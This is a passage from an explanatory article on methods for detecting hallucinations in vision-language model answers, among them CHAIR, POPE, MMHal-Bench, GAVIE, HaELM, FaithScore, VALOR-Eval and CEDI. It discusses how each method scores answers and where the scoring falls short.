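# Using language models to detect hallucinations in conversations about images

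## What counts as a hallucination about an image, and why is a language model used to find it?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text, so a user can show it a photograph and ask a series of questions about it. Most such models combine an existing vision encoder, which turns the picture into numerical features, with an existing language model, which writes the reply. In LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, a single matrix W connects the two. It converts the image features Z into H = W·Z, a sequence of vectors the same size as the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them together with the question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats LLaVA as a minimal version of this design and attributes most of its behaviour to training on conversational examples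 rather than to the architecture.

A model's reply about an image is fluent whether or not the image supports it. Researchers call the unsupported statements hallucinations, and commonly use another language model to count them.

A photograph in the LLaVA paper shows people and luggage around a black SUV in an underground car park. Suppose a user asks what is going on, and the vision-language model (the answering model) replies that some people are packing suitcases into a red SUV while a dog waits beside them. A second language model, the grader, receives the question, the reply and a written description of the photograph, and marks whatever conflicts with the description. It should accept the claim about packing and flag the SUV's colour. How it should treat the dog depends on whether the description would include a dog if one were there.

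### The kinds of hallucination

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define a hallucination as content that the image contradicts or does not support. Their annotators sort errors into inventions (something not in the picture), mischaracterizations (something in the picture but wrongly described), misread text, miscounts and other errors. Other schemes classify errors by the grammar of the claim. A strict example is *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks errors word by word. If an object does not exist, it marks only the word for the object. For a wrong attribute, it marks both the object and the property ("white shelf"), and for a wrong relation, it marks both objects and the words that link them ("mirror above the sink"). A fourth class covers wrong descriptions of the whole scene.

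Nearly all the hallucinations described in this literature are invented objects, wrong attributes, wrong relations, wrong counts or misread text, but papers classify the same error differently. If a model reports two cars where there is one, *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) classifies the mistake as an object-level error, *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as an attribute error, and Mickus and colleagues give it a separate class. Wrongly saying that a cup is on a table is an attribute error in the fuzzing paper and a relation error under the *HalLoc* definitions. Rates for "attribute hallucination" from two benchmarks may therefore measure different things.

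Some kinds of hallucination are also more common than others. *HALP* (2026) reports that eight vision-language models hallucinated on an average of 11.9% of items about attributes and 7.9% of items about objects. Seven of the eight did worse on attributes. A method that checks only whether objects exist misses these attribute errors, which are the more common kind.

### Omissions, hedges and claims about the world

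Leaving something out is not a hallucination. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, point out that a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list every object. An answer's coverage is the share of the picture's content that it mentions. Most graders of hallucination ignore coverage, so they don't penalize a model that avoids errors by writing very little. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, acknowledge that short or evasive replies can score well on their own hallucination benchmark, MMHal-Bench.

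Mickus and colleagues told their annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty, such as "it looks like", as hallucinations, because they considered uncertainty desirable. But an answer that hedges one claim can still contain a hallucination in another. Sun and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the gender of the person riding a parked motorcycle that has no rider. One model declines to guess the gender but adds that the rider could be a man or a woman, which wrongly assumes that there is a rider.

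Claims about the world outside the picture are harder to classify. Chen and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, meaning agreement with the image, from factuality, meaning agreement with established knowledge. If a model describes the glass pyramid at the Louvre correctly but gives the wrong year for its construction, the error is one of factuality, not faithfulness. Many real answers involve both. In another of Sun and colleagues' examples, the user asks where a photograph was taken, and the human-written reference answer infers an airport in Houston from a welcome sign. One model names a particular airport, George Bush Intercontinental, and Sun and colleagues present this as the more helpful reply. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators that a factual claim the image cannot verify is a hallucination, so under their rule naming the airport would count as one unless something in the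 picture identified it.

### Supported, contradicted, unmentioned

A grader that works from a description has to decide whether the description supports each claim, contradicts it, or doesn't mention it. For the luggage photograph, several captions support the claim about packing because they describe people loading a vehicle. One caption contradicts the claim about red paint by describing the vehicle as black, and none mentions the dog.

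The division comes from work on text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The survey notes that an extrinsic hallucination can be true.

In summarization, the person checking a summary has the same source document as the model that wrote it. In a conversation about an image, the answering model works from the image, but the grader works from someone's description of it. The description may omit something plainly visible in the image, and graders differ on whether to count a claim about it as a hallucination. The description may also be inconsistent. For example, two of the five luggage captions call the vehicle an SUV, and a third calls it a van.

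### Two earlier methods: CHAIR and POPE

Before language models took over the job, researchers counted hallucinated objects by matching words. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the best-known measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), in 2018. It uses COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs with human labels and captions, and considers only 80 kinds of object. The procedure splits a caption into words, makes them singular, and uses a list of synonyms to map them to the 80 kinds, so that "player" counts as a person. A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. Any object that appears in neither the image's labels nor its human captions is a hallucination. There are two scores:

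CHAIRs (sentence level) = sentences that name at least one hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

CHAIRi (object level) = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

One caption in the original paper describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the picture has no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions is absent, so its CHAIRi is 0.33. The sentence contains a hallucination, so its CHAIRs is 1. Another caption that left out the bench scored 0 on both, but it scored lower on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, with 0.54 against 0.87 for the caption with the bench.

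CHAIR scores depend heavily on the wording of the caption prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". Its object-level score rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and it changed places with another model in the ranking.

Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), drops the caption and asks the answering model yes/no questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are absent from the image. The test has three versions, in increasing order of difficulty, with absent objects that are picked at random, are common in the dataset, or often appear alongside what the picture contains (which the paper calls adversarial). InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the 2023 test, fell from 88.7% accuracy with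 random objects to 74.4% with adversarial ones. LLaVA said yes to at least 95% of the questions in every version, so it did little better than chance.

Li and colleagues also argue that POPE is the more stable measure. LLaVA's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) stayed between 66.6 and 68.7 across four wordings of the prompt. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered yes to almost every question, and a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.7 on a balanced set whatever the wording.

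A model that says "yes" to an absent object in this test may not mention that object when it describes the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this with mPLUG-Owl, another open model, using 100 COCO photographs and ten objects that models often hallucinate. The model said yes to more than 80% of the questions about absent objects. When asked to describe the image, it mentioned the objects it had said yes to only about 10% of the time. Li and colleagues had reported close agreement between answers and captions, but they found that objects which received a "no" almost never appeared in captions, and that objects in captions nearly always received a "yes". They did not measure how often a "yes" leads to a mention. They also chose two models with a reasonable balance of yes and no answers, which mPLUG-Owl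 lacked.

Both methods check only whether objects are present in the image. Suppose the user with the luggage photograph asks what difficulty the people face. The model answers that they are unloading suitcases from the car because its rear door has jammed, and that a sign behind them gives the closing time as ten o'clock. CHAIR gives this reply a perfect score of zero because the people, suitcases and car are all present. POPE doesn't use the reply. Under POPE, the model can be asked whether there is a suitcase in the image, and it will correctly say yes. But the captions describe the people putting luggage into the vehicle, so the reply has the action backwards, and nothing in the captions supports the jammed door or the sign.

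Matching rules would have to be added endlessly, one for unloading against packing, another for the sign, and so on. Wang and colleagues concluded that grading replies this complex requires a tool that understands them, and proposed using a language model. Such a model can compare "unloading" with "being packed for a trip" even if no one has listed them as opposites.

### Why a written description stands in for the image

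In 2023, the public version of GPT-4, the strongest grader then available, accepted only text. For this reason, Sun and colleagues explain, MMHal-Bench gives GPT-4 the names of the objects in the photograph and a human-written answer instead of the photograph.

The LLaVA team had already used a text-only GPT-4 to generate thousands of sample conversations about images for training their model. They gave it captions and object positions for COCO photographs in place of the images. They then used the same kind of text to have GPT-4 score LLaVA's replies from 1 to 10. These descriptions were readily available because people had annotated the photographs years earlier for other purposes. Visual Genome, a second collection, has even more detailed annotations. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, count about 21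 captioned regions in a typical image there.

Graders can now take images as input, but written descriptions remain in use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, grade whole conversations against scene graphs, which record a picture as a network. Each object is a node with its attributes attached, and each relation is a labelled link from one node to another. The main kinds of description are these:

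| Kind of description | What it contains | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | A few sentences by different people; five per image in COCO | Background objects, exact counts |
| Object list | Names of the kinds of object present | Attributes, relations, actions |
| Object positions | A name and box coordinates for each object | Colour, action, written text |
| Region captions | A short phrase and a box for each part of the picture | Facial expressions; whether two boxes show the same thing |
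| Scene graph | Objects, their attributes and the relations between them | Reasons, and anything outside the annotators' vocabulary |
| Human-written answer | A reference reply to one question | Whatever the question did not ask about |
| Detailed description | A long paragraph by someone who studied the image | Whatever the writer could not make out |

Designers often combine captions and bounding boxes. Captions describe what is happening in an image and boxes show where things are, which is why LLaVA used both, according to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023). The paper also reports that GPT-4 handled box coordinates well while ChatGPT did poorly, so the same description can be more useful to one grader than to another.

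Even a detailed description of an image needs some interpretation. A Visual Genome example in the paper by Liu, Lin and colleagues lists a woman in a long dress and a woman in a yellow dress, whose bounding boxes almost coincide. The prompt includes a warning that heavily overlapping boxes may refer to the same object. A grader that only counted entries would find two women and could mark a correct answer of one as a miscount.

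Even a careful description of an image can leave out details a grader needs. Liu, Li and colleagues, who developed LLaVA, described one of their test photographs, an open refrigerator, shelf by shelf. Their description included a box of strawberries, a large non-fat yogurt, a blueberry yogurt, and a third yogurt of unknown brand and flavour. When asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt, LLaVA said yes. They count this as a failure and may be right, since the model may have confused strawberries and yogurt with strawberry yogurt. But a grader with only the description could not establish that the answer was false, because the third yogurt might have been strawberry.

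## How does a grader that cannot see the image judge an answer?

A text-only grader is a language model with a prompt, and its judgments depend mostly on the prompt. Sun and colleagues published their full MMHal-Bench prompt, which is about two pages long. Papers from 2026 still use it, so this section follows it from the choice of questions to the final score.

### The questions

MMHal-Bench has 96 image-question pairs, covering eight question types and twelve topics (animals, food, vehicles, sports and so on). The photographs come from OpenImages, a large public collection with labels for the objects in each picture. Sun and colleagues took only validation and test images and wrote new questions for them, to avoid testing models on material from their training. Each question type targets a mistake they had often observed:

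| Question type | Example question | Human-written answer | LLaVA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | What colour is the fire hydrant's cap? | Yellow | Red |
| Absent object | Is the jam on the bread strawberry? | There is no jam | Yes |
| Comparison | Which device is larger? | The iPod touch, not the iPod nano | The iPod, not the cell phone |
| Counting | How many oysters are there? | Five | Three |
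| Spatial relation | Where is the yellow boat relative to the yacht? | In front | Behind |
| Environment | Indoors or outdoors? | Indoors, in an ice stadium | Outdoors, on a frozen lake |
| Whole description | Describe the image in detail | A book, a pen and a television showing a man in a park | A man sitting in front of a television |
| Other | What is the book called? | *Proverbial Philosophy* | *The Over-Soul* |

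The image-question pairs in MMHal-Bench were chosen so that one model, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, would hallucinate on them. A model's hallucination rate on the benchmark therefore doesn't estimate how often it misleads ordinary users. The selection also puts that version of LLaVA at a disadvantage. It came last of the eleven models in the paper's results, with hallucinations in 84% of its answers, compared with 76% for a LLaVA about half its size. Even 84% is lower than one would expect for questions selected this way. The model may have answered some of them differently the second time, or GPT-4 may have missed some errors.

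Some of the pairs are also faulty. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked a random sample by hand and judged 79% of it valid, meaning that the question and reference answer were clear and correct and the type label fitted. If the reference answer is wrong, a grader can follow its instructions perfectly and still give the wrong verdict.

### The prompt

For each pair, GPT-4 receives the names of the objects in the image, the question, the human-written answer and the answering model's reply. These come after a definition, five worked examples and some cautions.

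The definition covers any "information not present or implied in the image or previous conversation". The word "implied" leaves room for inference. In one worked example, the object list is "Tree, Tower", and the question asks what environmental concerns the photo raises. The human-written answer mentions a smokestack and air pollution. The reply being graded also discusses sulphur dioxide, heart disease and global warming, none of which a photo could show. Sun and colleagues label it free of hallucination because these are general facts that follow from the smoke.

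Two of the five examples are marked "yes" for hallucination. In one, the reply miscounts cats, and in the other, it says a dog on a beach is near water. The three "no" examples have replies that are longer or vaguer than the human-written answer. After the examples, the prompt includes a caution that the human-written answer may not mention every object or attribute, and an instruction to encourage detailed analysis. Most of this discourages GPT-4 from flagging a claim merely because the human-written answer doesn't contain it.

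GPT-4 must then write a short explanation, followed by a rating. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what comes before. With the explanation first, GPT-4 can draw on the comparison it has just written out when it gives the rating, rather than writing an explanation that can only justify a rating already given.

The ratings run from 0 to 6:

| Rating | How informative | Hallucination |
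|---|---|---|
| 6 | Very, with good analysis or reasoning | No |
| 5 | Very | No |
| 4 | Somewhat | No |
| 3 | Not | No |
| 2 | Very | Yes |
| 1 | Somewhat | Yes |
| 0 | Not | Yes |

Two results come out of the same 96 ratings:

Average score = sum of the ratings ÷ 96

Hallucination rate = number of answers rated 0, 1 or 2 ÷ 96

### Two answers, worked through to a rating

In the cat example, the object list is "Lynx, Cat", the question is how many cats are visible, and the reply is "There is one cat in the image." The object list isn't enough to check the reply, because it names kinds of object without counting them, and both names could refer to one animal. The human-written answer gives the number as two, so GPT-4 finds the reply false. It then has to choose a score of 0, 1 or 2. Sun and colleagues' example stops at "Hallucination: Yes" and gives no score. Both 0 and 1 are defensible,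 because the reply addresses the question directly but its only piece of information is wrong.

In the Houston example, the human-written answer infers from a welcome sign that the photograph shows an airport in Houston. The object list contains clothing, luggage, a building and people, but nothing that identifies an airport. According to the reply, the scene is at the entrance of an airport terminal, but the image does not reveal which airport it is. Sun and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because a model may express uncertainty or fail to answer fully. The rating must therefore be at least 3. A 4 is the natural choice because identifying an airport but not the city fits "somewhat informative".

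A stricter reader could object to two parts of that reply. It mentions a terminal entrance, which appears in neither the object list nor the human-written reference answer. It also suggests that the image doesn't reveal the city, but the person who wrote the reference read the city's name off the sign. If GPT-4 counted either point as a false claim, the reply's score would drop from 4 to 1.

If the answer about the cats scores 1 and the answer about Houston scores 4, a benchmark of these two questions would have an average score of 2.5 and a hallucination rate of 50%.

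### What the scale rewards

The average score mixes truth with informativeness, so it can rise while hallucinations stay just as common. In the original paper, Sun and colleagues trained a model called LLaVA-RLHF on human preferences that favoured replies with fewer hallucinations. For the smaller of two model sizes, this training raised the average score from 1.76 to 2.05, while the hallucination rate went from 67% to 68%. For the larger, the score rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the rate from 55% to 57%. The changes in the rate amount to one or two answers out of 96. On this benchmark, the training made replies more informative, as rated by GPT-4, but didn't reduce how often they contained hallucinations.

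GPT-4 also has little guidance on informativeness. All five worked examples end in yes or no, so none shows the difference between a 3 and a 5. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) includes a manual check of MMHal-Bench verdicts and reports many cases where the score understated how helpful a reply was.

The scale strongly favours the short or evasive replies that Sun and colleagues warn about. If a model answered every question by saying that it could not tell from the image, each reply should get a 3 by the rule in the Houston example. The model would average 3.00 with a hallucination rate of zero, while the best average in the paper's results was 2.53. GPT-4 might give lower scores on the twelve questions about absent objects, since saying that you cannot tell the flavour of the jam implies that there is jam. But even with a 0 on all twelve, the evasive model would average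 about 2.6, which is still above the best result.

Long answers face the opposite problem. A reply falls in the lower half of the scale whether it has one false detail or ten. In the dog-on-the-beach example, one false detail fails a five-sentence reply. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a reply with two claims would fail about 10% of the time and a reply with twenty would fail about 64% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but a model that says more will generally fail more often, even if each of its claims is just as reliable.

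The benchmark is also small, with only twelve questions of each type, so changing one answer's rating from 0 to 6 shifts the average for its type by half a point. Some papers still compare methods type by type. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) proposes a way to reduce hallucination and reports the highest ratings on five of the eight types. A difference of a few tenths on one type could come from a single answer.

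Yan and colleagues argue that language models cannot grade the degree of hallucination consistently or accurately, even with detailed guidelines. For their own benchmark, HQH, they replace the graded score with two simpler tasks. The grader decides whether the main answer matches the reference, then counts any extra claims that contradict the image content. A response is hallucinated if its main answer is wrong or it contains at least one such claim.

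Rating the main answer separately from the added claims shows differences that a single rating would hide. GLM-4V-9B, an open model, and Qwen-VL-7B had almost equal overall hallucination rates, at 42% and 40%. GLM-4V-9B got fewer main answers wrong (32%, against 40% for Qwen-VL-7B), but it added an average of 0.44 false claims per answer, while Qwen-VL-7B added only 0.04. GLM-4V-9B is therefore the better choice for someone who wants only the direct answer, but someone who will read the whole reply has reason to prefer Qwen-VL-7B.

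### GAVIE: a richer description and two scores

In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced GAVIE (GPT4-Assisted Visual Instruction Evaluation) as part of their work on robust instruction tuning. For ordinary photographs, GAVIE gives GPT-4 Visual Genome's region captions and their bounding boxes instead of a human-written answer. GPT-4 is prompted to act as a "smart teacher" and score several replies at once, from 0 to 10, on relevancy (whether the reply follows the instruction) and accuracy (whether it fits the image).

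One of the paper's examples shows a takeaway meal, which GPT-4 receives as some fifty captions about rice, carrots, a wrapped spoon and so on. The instruction tells the answering model to notice the red wine glass beside the white container, but no caption mentions a wine glass. GPT-4 scored the replies as follows:

| Reply | Relevancy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that the image has no red wine glass | 10 | 10 |
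| Confirms the glass and the container | 6 | 1 |
| Describes the food and ignores the glass | 2 | 8 |
| States that the glass is beside the container | 6 | 1 |
| Repeats compliments about the idea | 1 | 1 |

The reply about the food would be hard to place on the MMHal-Bench scale. The two scores used here show that it is mostly true but irrelevant. Because accuracy is scored from 0 to 10, a small mistake can also lower the score less than a wholly invented scene does.

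MMHal-Bench's prompt describes each rating in words, but GAVIE's doesn't define what a 4 or a 7 means. Liu and colleagues interpret accuracy scores of 6 to 8 as "minor errors" and 3 to 5 as "partly accurate", but only in their analysis of the results. GPT-4 also has to give the score before the reason. In the wine-glass example, it gave the reply about the food an 8 for accuracy, then called the description detailed and accurate. The only shortcoming it mentioned was the missing wine glass, so it may have deducted two accuracy points for a fault that belongs under relevancy.

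GAVIE is easier to apply to new questions without a human-written answer, but the grader then has one fewer way to resolve conflicts in the description. For example, the captions for the takeaway meal variously describe the meat as chicken, beef and pork. Liu and colleagues supply a reference answer for images outside Visual Genome and for questions about knowledge, such as the trend in a chart. GPT-4 then checks only whether the reply contradicts the reference. In their example, the reference gives the size of a significant decrease in US imports, and a reply that mentions only a decrease passes.

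Liu and colleagues used GAVIE on 1,000 instructions, many of which contained deliberate falsehoods. All six models in their main comparison, including their own, scored higher on relevancy than on accuracy. InstructBLIP, the best of the existing models, scored 7.34 for relevancy and 5.93 for accuracy. Its accuracy was 5.50 when the instruction mentioned something absent from the image and 2.18 when the instruction wrongly described an object that was present.

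### HaELM: a small model trained to give the verdict

MMHal-Bench and GAVIE both rely on a large commercial model and a careful prompt. Wang and colleagues instead trained a small model only to grade. Their model, HaELM (Hallucination Evaluation based on Large Language Models), starts from LLaMA-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. HaELM receives the human-written captions of a COCO photograph and another model's description of the same photograph, and outputs only "yes" or "no".

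Training such a grader takes thousands of descriptions with known verdicts, and labelling them by hand would be slow. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write them, in three steps:

1. They asked several vision-language models to describe images, and marked the real hallucinations by hand.
2. They gave ChatGPT the human captions of other images and asked for short descriptions with "a few obvious incorrect associations". They revised this prompt until people found the invented errors similar to the real ones.
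3. They asked ChatGPT for detailed descriptions that kept strictly to the captions, to serve as clean examples.

One set of captions describes a man riding a decorated elephant in a night-time parade. ChatGPT's flawed version adds heavy rain and a crowd throwing confetti. From 10,000 COCO images, Wang and colleagues obtained 10,000 hallucinated and 10,000 clean descriptions. They then trained LLaMA with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training took two hours on one graphics processor.

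HaELM was cheaper to run than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. It graded three models in 0.2 hours, while GPT-3.5 took 1.6 hours and cost $6.60. HaELM also runs on a user's own computer, so the data stay private and the grader doesn't change when a company updates its model.

Wang and colleagues tested both graders on real descriptions with human annotations. HaELM agreed with the annotators on 61% and GPT-3.5 on 64%, so the paper says that HaELM reaches about 95% of ChatGPT's performance. The two graders make different mistakes. HaELM caught only 42% of the hallucinated descriptions, compared with 67% for GPT-3.5, but it was better at accepting descriptions without hallucinations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the simulated errors did not cover all the patterns of real ones. ChatGPT was asked to make its errors obvious, so they are probably easier to spot than a vision-language model's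 real errors.

HaELM also missed more hallucinations from some models than from others. It caught 58% of MiniGPT-4's hallucinated descriptions, 43% of mPLUG-Owl's and 26% of LLaVA's. Wang and colleagues then ran it on descriptions of 5,000 test photographs. With the prompt "Describe this image", it flagged 20% of LLaVA's descriptions and 36% of mPLUG-Owl's, and they concluded that LLaVA hallucinated least. But the accuracy figures from their earlier test imply that human annotators had found hallucinations in about 39% of LLaVA's descriptions and 37% of mPLUG-Owl's. Unless the descriptions in the two tests differed greatly, LLaVA scored better than mPLUG-Owl largely because HaELM missed more of its hallucinated descriptions.

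HaELM's yes/no verdict penalizes long answers as much as the MMHal-Bench scale does. When Wang and colleagues raised the maximum length of mPLUG-Owl's descriptions from 128 to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the share that HaELM flagged rose from 33.1% to 37.0%. They noticed that the model often began with a concise, accurate passage and then started inventing details. The longer descriptions in their data may therefore have contained less accurate text as well as more text.

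### Which of these graders researchers still use

MMHal-Bench has lasted best. Its questions and prompt have stayed largely the same while the judging model has changed:

- *Attention Reallocation* used GPT-4 in March 2025.
- GPT-4o is the judge in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), *CHASD* (2026) and *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026).
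- *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), from August, uses a fixed version of GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025.

All five papers propose or study ways of reducing hallucination, so they use the benchmark to decide whether a method works. Scores from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mini are not directly comparable, even with an identical prompt, because the two judges may use different thresholds between "somewhat" and "very" informative.

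Researchers also process the ratings differently. *Attention Reallocation* converts the hallucination rate into a faithfulness score from 0 to 6 and reports it beside the average rating, which partly separates truth from informativeness. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* assigns a 0 whenever the judge's output contains no single valid rating. Since every rating below 3 counts towards the hallucination rate, the judge's formatting failures are counted as hallucinations by the answering model.

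Fewer papers use GAVIE. *AVHBench* (2024) adapted GAVIE's prompt to captions for videos with sound, kept GPT-4 as the judge, and reported only the accuracy score in the main paper because the instructions were simple. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) reports both scores.

Papers from 2025 mention HaELM mainly as earlier work. *HalLoc* lists it in a comparison of datasets as one that labels whole responses and does not mark the type of error. Chen and colleagues write in their survey that HaELM achieves 95% of GPT's accuracy "in detecting hallucinations", but that figure covers both hallucinated and clean descriptions. On the hallucinated ones alone, HaELM reached about 63% of GPT-3.5's accuracy.

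## How does a grader find the particular statement that is wrong?

HaELM gives a whole description a yes or a no, and MMHal-Bench gives a whole reply one rating. Neither shows which statement was wrong, and on long answers a single verdict may not separate better models from worse ones. Li and colleagues, whose 2026 framework CEDI grades whole conversations about an image, asked people to mark the wrong phrases in three models' replies. Every conversation contained at least one error, so one verdict per conversation would have given all three models the same score. The share of sentences marked as containing errors did differ, at 27% for InternVL3-8B, 38% for LLaVA-1.5, and 49% for LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA, an add-on for reducing hallucination.

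Most finer graders split the answer into claims, check each claim against a description of the image or the image itself, and count the failures. They differ in what they treat as one claim and in how they decide whether a claim matches.

### FaithScore: one fact at a time

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, break an answer into the smallest pieces of information that can be true or false on their own. They do this in three steps:

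1. ChatGPT cuts the answer at its punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. "The boy is wearing a green shirt" is descriptive. A remark that sidewalks are a common place for skateboarding is analytical, and the grader ignores it from here on.
2. ChatGPT rewrites each descriptive piece as atomic facts about objects, relations, colours, counts and other attributes. A red velvet couch with a cat lying on it becomes five facts: there is a couch, there is a cat, the cat is lying on the couch, the couch is red, and the couch is velvet.
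3. A vision-language model looks at the image and answers yes or no to each fact.

The last step makes FaithScore a sighted grader, but the first two would work equally well in front of a written description. There are two scores:

FaithScore = facts the image supports ÷ all facts

Sentence-level FaithScore = 1 − (descriptive pieces with at least one false fact ÷ all descriptive pieces)

If the animal on the couch is really a dog, two of the five facts are false and the answer scores 60%. Its sentence-level score is zero, because its only piece contains an error.

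Jing and colleagues measured the accuracy of each step. ChatGPT labelled 91% of the pieces correctly, and in a sample of 100 answers it invented only 2% of the facts it wrote. The last step was the least accurate, with LLaVA-1.5, the best of seven checkers, judging 85% of the facts correctly. If these errors were independent, all three steps would handle only about three quarters of the facts correctly. LLaVA-1.5 also ranked first among the six models that the paper then scored. That ranking may be deserved, but a model that checks its own answers could also repeat its own mistakes.

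Models can rank differently when they are scored by sentence instead of by fact. On questions about 1,000 COCO photographs, LLaVA came second by facts (0.836) and mPLUG-Owl fourth (0.717). On the sentence-level score, mPLUG-Owl came second (0.729) and LLaVA fourth (0.704). The order changed because LLaVA's false facts, about 16% of its total, were spread over 30% of its pieces, while the 28% of mPLUG-Owl's facts that were false fell in only 27% of its pieces.

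Errors bunch together like this when a model invents something and then elaborates on it. *Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a zebra photograph whose description adds a kangaroo that hops near the zebras and seems to be foraging. The paper calls this an event hallucination, and reports that such inventions make up a larger share of the errors in descriptions of more than 20 tokens than in shorter ones. A splitter could turn the kangaroo into four false facts: that it exists, that it is hopping, that it is near the zebras and that it is foraging. Because FaithScore measures how much of the text is false rather than how many mistakes the model made, it would then penalize this one mistake four times as heavily as a wrong colour.

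### VALOR-Eval: matching against a list

*VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares the answer with a list that people wrote. For some of the benchmark's 211 images, annotators listed every object in the foreground and background. For others, they recorded colours and counts, relative positions, or the order of the objects by size. The answering model gets a different instruction for each kind of image, such as to describe all the objects or to rank them from large to small.

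GPT-4, which doesn't see the image, then extracts the features that the answer mentions. For objects, the prompt limits it to concrete things and rules out words such as "atmosphere", "excitement" and "background". Next, GPT-4 matches the extracted features to the annotators' list and labels each match as direct or broader. A direct match has the same meaning, as when the answer mentions a plaid shirt and the list has a checkered one. A broader match is true but vaguer, as when the answer mentions red clothes and the list has a red dress. Any extracted feature that matches nothing on the list counts as a hallucination.

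Faithfulness = features with a direct or broader match ÷ features the answer mentions

Coverage = listed features with a direct match ÷ all listed features

A model that uses a vague word, such as "animal" for every dog, therefore makes no faithfulness errors but gets no coverage credit for finding the dogs.

CHAIR, the older word-matching method, cannot detect hallucinated objects outside its 80 categories. Qiu and colleagues annotated 20 COCO images afresh and used them to compare CHAIR with a method in which GPT-4 does the extraction and matching. They subtracted a point for each object that a method wrongly flagged. The GPT-4 method detected 89% of the objects hallucinated by InstructBLIP, and CHAIR detected 11%. For objects hallucinated by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the figures were 82% and 6%. These percentages are consistent with totals as small as 9 and 17 hallucinated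 objects, so the exact values mean little, but the gap is very large.

### Coverage as a counterweight

The results from VALOR-Eval show why a faithfulness score needs a second number beside it:

| Model | Faithfulness, objects | Coverage, objects | Faithfulness, average of all tests | Coverage, average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu2 | 94.2% | 14.1% | 75.0% | 8.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 72.1% | 24.7% | 61.3% | 25.9% |
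| GPT-4V | 61.6% | 38.8% | 54.6% | 28.0% |

Emu2 had the highest average faithfulness of the ten models and the lowest average coverage. On these averages, for a picture with 20 listed objects, Emu2 would name about three objects, nearly all of them correct. GPT-4V would name about thirteen, of which eight are on the list and five are not. Emu2 scores much higher on faithfulness, but someone who needs to know what is in a room might well prefer GPT-4V's answer despite the five errors.

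FaithScore doesn't penalize a model for generating fewer facts, as Jing and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest reporting the average length of the answers beside the score, but length is a poor substitute for a penalty because a model can write a long answer about one object.

Li and colleagues object to making the grader responsible for coverage. Brief captions and answers to single questions are supposed to leave things out, so a low coverage score may only show that the model followed instructions. They argue that the questioner should instead ask about different parts of the picture until the conversation has covered it. This seems right for conversations, where someone controls the questions, but for a fixed set of answers, coverage remains the simplest way to notice that a model has said very little.

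### CEDI: comparing two graphs

A list of objects leaves out how the objects relate to one another. *PoSh* (2025), a method that uses scene graphs to guide a language-model judge, gives an example of a test of detailed perception in which a model must specify who is pouring the water in a picture. A list of the objects in that picture would be the same whoever was pouring.

CEDI's grader checks relations by turning the answering model's words into a graph of their own. A language model (the parser) reads the transcript sentence by sentence and extracts objects, attributes and relations, such as "telephone, on, desk". The grader merges these into one predicted graph, P. It drops nouns that WordNet, a large dictionary database, does not class as physical things. It then compares P with the annotated scene graph, A, by graph edit distance, which is the cost of the cheapest series of edits that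 turns one graph into the other:

GED(P, A) = the minimum, over all series of edits that turn P into A, of the summed cost of the edits

An edit can delete, insert or replace an object or a relation. A deletion removes something that the model mentioned and the annotation lacks. An insertion supplies something that the model left out. The total therefore mixes hallucinations with omissions. To isolate the hallucinations, Li and colleagues first find the overlap, O, which holds whatever appears in both graphs once synonyms have been aligned. They then measure the distance from the overlap to the predicted graph:

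GED_hal = GED(O, P)

Everything in O is also in P, so this distance consists only of what the model added.

Two errors from their paper can be combined into one example. LLaVA-1.5 described a black cat on a desk where there was no cat, and Qwen3-VL-8B said a telephone was on a stack of papers when it stood directly on the desk. Suppose a picture shows a desk, a monitor, a telephone and a chair, and a model answers that there is a monitor on the desk, a telephone on some papers, and a cat.

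| | Annotated graph | Model's answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | desk, monitor, telephone, chair | desk, monitor, telephone, cat, papers | desk, monitor, telephone |
| Relations | monitor on desk; telephone on desk | monitor on desk; telephone on papers | monitor on desk |

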